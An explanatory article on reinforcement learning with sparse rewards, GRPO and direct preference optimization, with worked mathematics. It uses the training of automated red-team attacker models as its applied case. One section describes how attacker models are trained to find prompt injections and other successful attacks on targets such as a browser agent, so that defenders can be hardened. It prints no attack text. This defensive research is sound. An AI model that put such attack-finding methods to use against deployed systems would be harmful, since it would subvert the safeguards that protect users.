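# Sparse rewards and preference pairs, with the training of red-team attackers as the applied case

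## Rewards, failed attempts and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system improves by attempting a task and receiving a score for the result. Its classic problems are games and robot control, but since about 2019 developers have also used it on language models, first to make their output match people's tastes and later to improve their performance in mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The system learns from differences between scores, so it has little to learn from when nearly every attempt fails and scores zero. Preference learning uses pairs of attempts at the same task, with a label for the better one. This makes some use of failed attempts, since a failed attempt can be the worse half of a pair, or even the better half if the other attempt was worse still.

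### Policies, attempts and rewards

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. Its policy maps the room's temperature to heater on or heater off, and the thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A language model's policy maps the text so far to a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. An attempt, also called an episode, rollout or trajectory, is one complete try at a task.

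Policy gradient methods compute the small change to the model's parameters that would make an attempt more probable, then multiply that change by the attempt's score. A positive score makes the attempt more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose a language model must multiply 17 by 24. Its success probability, p, is 0.1, because it writes out the intermediate steps in one attempt out of ten, which always gives the correct answer of 408, and guesses wrong in the rest. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Let a single adjustable number, the log-odds of writing out the steps, stand in for the model's billions of parameters. Each update to that number is multiplied by the reward. With a step size of 1, a correct attempt adds 0.9 to it, which raises p from 10% to about 21%. A wrong guess adds nothing,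 so nine attempts in ten leave the model unchanged.

Failed attempts can still contribute to the update, even in this example. Most methods subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, from the reward before multiplying it by the gradient of the log-probability. With a baseline of 0.1, the correct attempt scores 0.9 and the guess scores −0.1, which pushes the policy slightly away from guessing. This push is 0.01, compared with 0.81 for a success. Averaged over many attempts, the update is 0.09 with or without the baseline. Lambert gives the general identity behind this, which holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action. A good baseline reduces the random scatter of the updates without changing their average.

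A dense reward, like the thermostat's, arrives often during an attempt. A sparse reward arrives only at the end and is zero for almost every attempt. A reward can arrive only at the end without being sparse. For example, a model that gets half its sums right is graded once at the end of each sum, and it can learn from that easily. Sparsity depends on the policy as much as on the task, so a task's reward can stop being sparse once the policy improves.

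Developers can also make a reward denser by scoring intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, tried a single reward at the end of each solution. It also tried a reward at the end of each reasoning step, because one final reward may be too little for complex problems. Step scores help with credit assignment, or working out which steps of an attempt caused its result. However, they require a scorer, in this case a second trained model whose mistakes become part of the training signal.

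### Comparing an attempt with its group

*DeepSeekMath* is better known for an algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), that finds its baseline by simple means. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model about as large as the policy to predict rewards. GRPO instead has the policy attempt the same task several times, 64 times per question in the original experiments, and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

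Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every word of the attempt receives that same advantage as its multiplier.

If one of eight attempts at 17 × 24 is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With four correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives a lone success extra weight. Lambert reports a disagreement about whether it should. Dividing biases training toward questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong, but some of those are the hard questions where a rare success is most valuable. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean but don't divide.

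GRPO already compares a failed attempt with a better one, as long as the group contains a success. If all the attempts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no learning signal.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of two attempts at the same task, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are relative, so the chosen answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out, and a model can learn from well-labelled pairs even when every answer is wrong.

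In the original arrangement, a person reads two answers and picks the better one, sometimes rating the difference on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Developers commonly reduce these ratings to better or worse before training, which discards the strength of the preference. They ask for comparisons mainly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. People also tend to prefer long or flattering answers, and training can pass both biases on to the model.

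A judge model can take the person's place. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting human preferences, to score several answers to each request, and paired the highest with the lowest. For mathematics, they used a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one and accepts equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 0.5, and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. They skipped problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong, because these gave no pairs, and GRPO would have learned nothing from them either.

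A progress score measures how far a failed attempt got, so it can distinguish two failures that a pass/fail checker would mark the same. For example, a faulty program can be scored by the number of tests it passes. The score can be misleading, though, because an attempt can get far with an approach that can't succeed.

Labels from people and judge models are noisy, and the usual way to handle the noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It assigns each attempt a hidden quality score r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

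P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training starts with the preference labels and finds the scores that make them most probable. Because the model scores quality with a single number, it cannot represent a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

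The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of −9 and −8 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 2. This helps when successes are rare, because two bad attempts make as valid a pair as two excellent ones. But the formula has no zero point, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the better attempt was any good.

Developers can use preference pairs to fit a reward model, then train the policy on that model's scores with a policy gradient method. Or they can skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs and measures the policy's changes from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy.

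Offline training uses attempts that developers collected beforehand, while online training uses fresh attempts by the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, measured by the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the attempts. Refreshing after every update is online training, and never refreshing is offline training. They also tested intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. DPO can learn from attempts that a different model wrote, whereas GRPO normally needs attempts by the policy in training.

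*DeepSeekMath* compared old and fresh attempts in a simpler method that trains only on correct solutions. The two did about equally well early on, when the policy still resembled its starting point, but fresh attempts did clearly better later. An experiment that compares offline DPO with online GRPO changes both the freshness of the attempts and the use of pairs, so its result can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

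### Red teaming as a learning problem

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. People can do it by hand, but they are expensive and can test only a limited range of cases. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) was an early demonstration that a language model could do part of the work. One model wrote test questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier identified tens of thousands of offensive replies.

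Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) formalize this setup in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker model receives a goal and writes an input, a target model responds, and a judge scores the response. Training changes the attacker to raise its expected score, so the attacker is the policy and the judge's score is the reward. For some goals, the judge is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the response, and the score is its probability of "yes". The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal it was given.

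Developers then use the failures to fix the target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for an agent that operates a web browser. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI trained an attacker to find injections that worked, then trained new versions of the agent to ignore them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and a population of defenders at the same time. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI used the resulting attacks in training GPT-5.6. In a red-teaming exercise held out from that training, fewer than 4% of attacks against GPT-5.6 succeeded.

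Each repair to the defender removes attacks that used to earn reward, which makes the next attacker harder to train. Getting an agent to send an email or make a payment also takes many steps, and OpenAI calls the success signals "sparse and delayed". In *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter attacker trained directly against either of two GPT-5.6 models found no working attack at the start, received only zero rewards, and ended with a success rate of 0%.

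Wallace and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, that more robust targets will provide a better learning signal for stronger attackers. Both views can be right. Their attacker started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and could test drafts on the target before submitting one. It also faced defenders of varying strength, so it kept winning some of the time. A small model that faces only the finished target lacks these advantages.

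Some designs give the attacker more feedback than a pass or a fail. Wallace and colleagues scored attacks on a model's refusal of harmful requests by how close the response came to a full violation, which amounts to a progress score. OpenAI's browser attacker could read a full trace of the target's simulated behaviour before committing to an attack. The attacker could use the trace to revise its next draft, but the trace did not change the final reward.

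A red team needs varied attacks as well as successful ones, because an attacker that keeps finding the same weakness gives developers little to repair. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran an attacker, a defender and a judge through 24 rounds of training and found that the attacks became less varied. Attacks that resembled earlier successes had a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than attacks that resembled earlier failures. Tava attributes the narrowing to rewarding only success, which acts through the group-relative advantage. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

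### What a pair could add

Does pairing attempts add information, or does it only use the same information better?

When a checker marks one attempt right and another wrong, the marks already show which is better, so pairing the attempts adds no information. If training on the pair beats a policy gradient method, the gain must come from the algorithm, such as the weight it puts on the failure or its ability to reuse old attempts.

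If two attempts both fail and earn zero reward, a judge that can tell which came closer adds new information. That information comes from the judge, so a developer could also give the judge's scores to GRPO as numerical rewards. Asking the judge for a comparison may still work better, because picking the better of two failures may be easier than scoring each one consistently. An experiment to isolate the effect of pairing would have to keep the judge and the attempts the same and change only whether the learner receives scores or pairs.

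## Why rare successes teach slowly

A policy that seldom succeeds is hard to train for three separate reasons. It may not find a success at all, the update after a success may be too small to change the policy, and that update may not reinforce the steps that caused the success. A fix for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved, though people often call all three "sparse reward".

### Waiting for a success

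If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.01 that is 100 attempts, but there is a 37% chance of no success in the first 100 and a 5% chance of none in the first 300.

p falls quickly as the number of steps in a task grows. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step goes right half the time, and a single error ruins the attempt. All ten go right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in 1,000 attempts. For twenty steps, it is about once in a million. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) tests exploration methods on a task of this kind, called the chain. The learner moves along a row of N states, a wrong action ends the attempt, and only the last state carries a reward. A learner that picks actions at random reaches that state with probability 2^−(N−1), and until it does,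 it has no reward information to guide its choices.

The same arithmetic also helps a learner that improves at each step. If each step goes right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the ten-step task succeeds about six times as often, and at 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts. But a pass/fail reward reflects these improvements only when an attempt fully succeeds. The wait for a reward therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to good answers, and some theorems give lower bounds on the number of attempts in terms of coverage.

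One success is also weak evidence about how to change the policy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats each attempt as a noisy estimate of the gradient and considers one direction in which the parameters could move. With pass/fail rewards and a success rate of p, the estimate's average along that direction is at most √p times its typical size (the root mean square). At p = 0.01, the average is at most a tenth of the typical size. It takes on the order of 1/p attempts to find out whether to move forwards or backwards. The proof applies to a gradient without a baseline, early in training, when attempts still come from a policy close to the starting one. A baseline would help little, because with a baseline of p each failure has a multiplier of only −p.

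### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO needs a success and a failure in the same group. All G attempts in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G, so

P(silent group) = p^G + (1−p)^G

When successes are rare, only the second term matters. All eight attempts in a group of eight fail about 66% of the time at p = 0.05 and 92% of the time at p = 0.01. A group of eight is more likely than not to be silent once p drops below about 0.083, and a group of 64 once p drops below about 0.011. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the threshold for groups of any size and gives the share of silent groups as 85% at the worst point of training.

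Sorting the same number of attempts into larger groups does not make a success more likely. At p = 0.01, 64 attempts at a problem contain at least one success 47% of the time, whether the developer arranges them as eight groups of eight or as one group of 64. The only difference is that a lone success in the larger group is compared with 63 failures instead of seven.

### The size of a GRPO update

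How far does the policy move once a group does contain a success? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact answer for pass/fail rewards. Suppose k of the G attempts succeed. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(k(G−k)) / G

Each success then has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G−k)/(Gσ), and each failure has an advantage of −k/(Gσ).

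Every attempt also has a score vector, which is the gradient of its log-probability. (This "score" is a term from statistics and has nothing to do with the reward.) Write s₊ for the mean score vector of the successes and s₋ for that of the failures. GRPO multiplies each attempt's score vector by its advantage and averages over the group:

update = (1/G) × [k × (G−k)/(Gσ) × s₊ − (G−k) × k/(Gσ) × s₋]

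Both terms contain the factor k(G−k)/(G²σ). Since k(G−k)/G² is σ², that factor is just σ, and

update = σ × (s₊ − s₋) = √(k(G−k)) / G × (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference s₊ − s₋ sets the direction of the update, away from what the failures had in common and towards what the successes had in common. It is also the average difference over all k(G−k) success-failure pairs, so GRPO with pass/fail rewards already compares every success with every failure in its group. The paper's abstract calls the standard deviation "exactly the size of the training update", which is slightly too strong because the size also depends on the length of s₊ − s₋. That length equals one only in special cases, such as a model with a single parameter.

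In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one and zero with none. A lone success therefore has two-thirds of the multiplier of an even split, so its update is not small. Without the division by σ, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is σ², which is 0.11 for a lone success, or 44% of the 0.25 for an even split.

Hard problems do much worse on average because their silent groups count as zero. As groups grow, the average multiplier approaches √(p(1−p)). Bay and Yearick define a group size's fidelity as the fraction of this limit that it reaches on average. To reach 95% fidelity, a problem with p = 0.5 needs a group of 11, a problem with p = 0.1 needs 36, and a problem with p = 0.05 needs 69. Their approximate rule, G ≈ 1/(8εp(1−p)) for a shortfall of ε, gives 10, 28 and 53. The rule underestimates the group sizes needed for hard problems because it omits much of the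 effect of silent groups.

At the common group size of eight, fidelity is 93% at p = 0.5, 54% at p = 0.05 and 26% at p = 0.01. The shortfall is largest on the problems where success is rarest, so a developer can't correct it just by raising the learning rate, as they could if it were the same for every problem.

Bay and Yearick checked their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 problems with one adjustable parameter each, trained for 150 steps with eight attempts per group. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 99% and Dr. GRPO reached 88%. A third method, DAPO, discards groups whose attempts all earn the same reward and samples replacements. It learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many attempts, because it still has to generate the groups it discards.

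These results are exact only under narrow conditions. The identity holds for pass/fail rewards and fresh attempts, and it leaves out both GRPO's clipping, which caps the change in each update, and its penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The simulation is even more limited because it has only one parameter per problem, so a success has no irrelevant steps to reinforce and the third difficulty never arises.

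### When rewards barely vary

An earlier theorem reaches a similar conclusion without assuming pass/fail rewards or groups. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any single input

length of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the output, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible outputs. If σ is close to zero, so is the gradient, whatever the level of the reward. A model whose attempts all earn 0.3 gets no more gradient than one whose attempts all earn zero.

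With pass/fail rewards, σ is roughly √p when p is small, so the bound shrinks with the cube root of p. A thousandfold drop in p lowers the bound only tenfold. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the actual gradient can be far smaller. In the one-parameter multiplication example, the average update was p(1−p), which shrinks in proportion to p when p is small. For a version of the chain task, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the gradient can be exponentially small in the number of steps. Many of the higher derivatives can be too, so a method that also used the objective's curvature would gain little information from it.

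Small gradients and missing successes usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one slows training. Razin and Zhou's team separated them with classification tasks that had only a few labels. They could look up the reward of every label and compute the gradient exactly, so training did not depend on finding a success by chance. For some examples, they had first trained the network on labels that excluded the one they would later reward. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, although it did well on the others. Supervised training, which shows the network the correct label, quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. The pattern held for two image classifiers and a small language model.

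For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning needs at least on the order of 1/σ² steps, while supervised training needs on the order of ln(1/σ). With pass/fail rewards, 1/σ² is about 1/p. This is the same factor as in the wait for a success, but here it applies even when the learner doesn't have to wait.

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default reduced the reward on the training questions from 0.10 to about 0.05 or lower. A higher rate enlarges every input's update by the same factor, so inputs with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing to the total. Some supervised training beforehand worked much better, and it also helps with several of the remedies for zero success. GRPO divides by σ separately for each problem, which partly offsets the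 shrinking of the gradient, but this doesn't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

The theorem implies that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives the policy's attempts nearly equal rewards, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A less accurate model whose rewards vary more can do better. Their experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. A pass/fail checker on a very hard problem is an extreme case, since it may make no mistakes and still return zero for almost every attempt.

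Too few usable updates can't fully explain why hard problems improve slowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often problems contributed to GRPO training in groups of eight. Hard problems contributed on 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. But each of the 156 hard problems counted contributed in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average problem that the model learned, yet still improved slowly. Division by σ wasn't holding them back either, since it enlarged their updates by about 17% more than those of easy problems. Something else must have slowed these 35, perhaps what the updates reinforced.

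### Which steps earned the reward

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, measured how poorly GRPO's single advantage for a whole attempt matches the quality of its individual steps. They took solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and had a language model split each solution into steps and judge every step without seeing whether the final answer was right. GRPO penalized the 51.5% of steps in failed solutions that were correct and rewarded the 6.6% of steps in successful solutions that were wrong.

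GRPO may penalize a step in one attempt and reward it in another, so the figures from Yu and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that GRPO suppresses valid reasoning. The net effect depends on the difference s₊ − s₋, in which anything equally common in successes and failures tends to cancel out, but only over many attempts of both kinds. When a group has one success, s₊ is the score vector of that attempt, including every detour and lucky mistake. Credit assignment is therefore hardest when successes are rare, which makes it easy to confuse with the other two difficulties.

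Working out which steps were right can also be the main obstacle when successes are fairly common. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on problems that chain L steps together and reward only the final answer. Beyond a critical length, the untrained model is right about one time in d, the same rate as guessing blindly among d options. If d is 10, it succeeds about once in ten tries. The gradient still shrinks exponentially with L, because there are on the order of d^L possible sequences of steps and a correct guess gives almost no information about which of them was right.

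Agents that act over many turns make this harder, because a single reward may follow dozens of commands and replies. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models. By the end of July 2026 it had collected 56 core methods for it, which suggests that none is standard yet.

### Silent groups in real data

Measured rates of silent groups are high, but not all of them measure rare success. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated from the recorded success rates that 44% of problems would give a silent group with groups of eight, and 17% still would with groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave nearly the same result, 43%.

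Some problems give no training signal because they are too easy. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Some of the unsolved problems are probably just very hard, since a problem the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick are therefore too pessimistic about the unsolved problems when they add the two figures and describe 11.2% of the problems as giving no signal at any group size.

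The same ambiguity affects figures from training runs. Yu and colleagues logged 16,882 steps of GRPO on MATH with groups of eight, and 58.8% of them produced silent groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. Such a rise can happen when training is going well, as in Bay and Yearick's simulation, where the share rose towards 100% because the policy had mastered the problems and nearly every attempt succeeded.

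A coding study, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring rare success. It trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 200 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, using groups of four attempts. The reward was zero for about the first 600 steps. Over the course of training, 83% of attempts earned no reward and 74% of groups gave no learning signal.

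Those two percentages don't fit a single success probability. If every exercise had p = 0.17 throughout, only about 48% of groups of four would be silent. The gap is probably there because p differs between exercises and changes during training. A model that always solves one sixth of the exercises and never solves the rest has about the same average, but all its groups are silent. An average success rate can therefore make a training set look much more useful than it is, so developers would do better to count silent groups directly.

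### A software-repair run that stalled

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a harder case. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. The model issued commands in a sealed environment and at first earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

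The first run collapsed within about 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens (words or word fragments). Verma blames the near-total lack of successes, together with settings that did nothing to stop the policy from narrowing. Groups with no successes can't have caused the collapse alone, because they don't change the policy, and this run had no penalty term that could have changed it instead. The collapse probably came from the few groups that contained a success, since GRPO reinforces everything in a lone success.

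Over five more versions, Verma made the training stable. One change added partial rewards for steps such as running commands and producing a code change, which eliminated the all-zero groups. The last version ran for 146 steps without collapsing but didn't learn. Its average reward was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at the end, and its best results came from the same tasks as before. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Passing one test is easier than passing them all, so the success rate under the original reward must have been lower. Even at 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight would have had no successful attempts and so provided no training signal.

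The partial rewards supplied the variation that the vanishing-gradient theorem requires, so the multiplier σ was no longer zero. But they rewarded activity, so the updates pushed the model toward busier attempts. Verma reports that the model made more edits and ran more tests without fixing more bugs. Varied rewards are necessary for learning, but they help only if the attempts with higher rewards are closer to success.

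Verma ranks six causes for the stall, with sparse reward first, followed by the misdirected partial rewards, the model's limited ability, the small number of tasks, the difficulty of telling which of about ten turns mattered, and the lack of any check before the end. Verma watched the runs closely, and this judgement may well be right. The runs can't confirm it, because all six conditions held at once in the final version and Verma did not vary them one at a time. The book presents the series as one change per version, but the last version alone changed the learning-rate schedule, the learning rate, two stabilizing terms and the limit on turns.

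By Verma's own rules, a single run can support a measurement averaged over many samples, such as the share of attempts that pass a test. It can't support a claim that a method reliably works or fails, because another random starting point might turn out differently. The SWE-bench case shows that training can be stable and have varied rewards without improving the model, but not how often that happens or whether a larger model or a better progress score would have helped. Verma organized the book around runs that broke, so its failures can't be used to estimate how often runs usually fail. The MBPP figures also need caution because they describe one small model on 200 exercises, and a stronger model would have met fewer silent groups on the same exercises.

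## What a preference pair takes from a failed attempt

A failed attempt with zero reward can change a policy only through comparison with another attempt, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only on such comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method from the same goal that earlier methods pursued with a reward model and a policy gradient.

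### From rewards to a loss on pairs

The goal is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a given task, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to attempt y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy. The policy should maximize

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both averages run over the policy's own attempts. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving.

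If the policy could give each attempt any probability at all, the best choice would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible attempt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

Putting this into the goal turns it into

β × ln Z − β × average of ln(π(y) / π*(y))

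The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is the negative of another KL divergence, so it is at most zero and equals zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. However, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two attempts at the same task have the same Z. The term β × ln Z therefore cancels. Write d for the change in the log-odds of the chosen attempt against the rejected one, measured from the reference policy:

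d = ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

For the best policy, the probability that the chosen attempt wins the comparison is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). DPO puts the policy in training in place of the best policy and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

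loss = ln(1 + exp(−βd))

Rafailov and colleagues call β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) the implicit reward of an attempt. The margin, βd, is the chosen attempt's implicit reward minus the rejected attempt's.

This derivation assumes that the policy can set the probability of each attempt freely and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards. Two well-known faults of DPO appear when these assumptions fail.

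### What each factor of the gradient does

Let s_c and s_r be the score vectors of the chosen and rejected attempts. A step that reduces the loss moves the parameters in the direction

β × w × (s_c − s_r), where w = 1 / (1 + exp(βd))

The difference s_c − s_r raises the chosen attempt's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The reference policy is fixed, so it affects only the weight w, the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering of the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and w is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3, but rises to 0.95 if training on other pairs has pushed the margin to −3. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or barely orders right. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a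 version without this weight could make the language model's output degenerate.

A larger β makes the first updates larger and also makes w decline sooner. At β = 0.1, the original default, a margin of 1 means the odds of the chosen attempt against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Because the probability of an attempt is a product over all its tokens, an average change of only about 5% per token is enough to produce this factor when each attempt has 100 tokens.

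### Imitating successes only

The obvious alternative to preference pairs is to train the policy to reproduce the successful attempts and discard the rest. At a success probability of 0.01, this discards 99 attempts in 100. For fresh attempts, including those failures would hardly improve the direction of the update.

Score vectors average to zero over everything a policy might write, since raising some probabilities lowers others. Let s₊ and s₋ be the long-run average score vectors of successes and failures. Then p × s₊ + (1−p) × s₋ = 0, and so

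s₊ − s₋ = s₊ / (1−p)

At p = 0.01, subtracting the failures makes the average update 1% larger without changing its direction. A failure picked at random also adds noise to the update.

Failures contribute more when a developer trains repeatedly on a stored set of attempts. The policy then no longer matches the one that wrote them, so the cancellation no longer holds. Imitation converges on the stored successes, while training on pairs keeps pushing the policy away from the failures. In a summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained one model on pairs of summaries and another on only the better summary of each pair. The model trained on pairs beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model trained on only the better summaries did not improve significantly over the starting model. The rejected summaries were clearly useful here, but the experiment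 did not involve rare success, because a chosen summary only had to be better than the other one in its pair.

A failure is also more useful if it resembles the success up to the mistake, because what the two share then cancels within the pair, without averaging over many attempts. When there is no success to imitate, only a comparison can use two failures.

### Three meanings of "dense"

People often call preference pairs a dense signal. This can mean that each success appears in several comparisons, that two failures can differ in a useful way, or that the training signal distinguishes between the steps of an attempt. A method can have any one of these properties without the others.

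In a group of eight attempts with one success, the success forms a pair with each of the seven failures. These seven pairs are not independent, because they share the same chosen attempt. If the score vectors are independent and each has variance V, a single pair has a variance of 2V, because it contains two attempts. The average of seven pairs with no attempts in common would have a variance of 2V/7, or 0.29V. The average of the seven pairs that share a success has a variance of V + V/7, or 1.14V. That makes them equivalent to 1.75 independent pairs, and even an unlimited number of failures would only raise this to two. By the same calculation, a group with four successes and four failures yields 16 pairs, equivalent to four independent ones.

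For this reason, the number of pairs in a dataset can be misleading. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings and made all six possible pairs from each set of four. This gave 150,000 pairs from 100,000 continuations, with each continuation in three pairs. They also derive a loss for whole rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, a generalization of Bradley-Terry that treats the ranking of a group as one observation.

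Now suppose that all eight attempts fail, with progress scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Labels based on success give no pairs. Progress scores allow 28 possible pairs, of which six tie at 0 and one ties at 1/4, leaving 21 in which one attempt scores higher than the other. On the first DPO update, every pair has the same weight, so the total push on an attempt is proportional to the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. The table compares this with the advantages GRPO would compute using the same progress scores as rewards.

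| Progress score | Number of attempts | Times chosen (each) | Times rejected (each) | Net push from pairs | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −0.83 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 | +0.12 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | +5 | +1.07 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | +7 | +2.02 |

Both methods can learn from this group, but the pairs record only the order of the attempts, while GRPO also uses the distances between their progress scores. An attempt that scored 1/4 gets a clear push upwards from the pairs but almost none from GRPO, because its score is barely above the group's average of 0.22. The stronger push is helpful if getting a quarter of the way is a real achievement, but harmful if attempts get that far by luck. A developer who trusts the distances can also weight each pair by the difference between its two scores.

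The score also has to measure something relevant. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, trained a language agent that uses search engines and other tools. They gave each attempt 1 point for a correct answer, subtracted up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length, and paired the best of four attempts with the worst. The small penalties make sense for choosing between correct attempts, but if all four attempts fail, the penalties are the only difference between their scores. The formula still usually produces a pair in that case, and the chosen attempt is the failure with the fewest calls and steps, which may be the one that gave up first.

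### Credit for individual steps

Does DPO also work out which steps mattered? Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave a partly positive answer. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

implicit reward = sum over tokens of β × ln(π(token) / π_ref(token))

with each probability conditional on the text before that token. Each term can be read as a reward for one token. The paper proves that any token-by-token reward compatible with the Bradley-Terry model can take this form, apart from adjustments that leave the best policy and the preferences unchanged.

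The theorem describes what DPO can represent and gives little information about what it will learn. Each label constrains only the difference between two sums of token rewards, and countless assignments of reward to tokens give the same difference. As *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the supervision is still at the level of the full sequence, so any finer credit assignment has to come from generalization across pairs.

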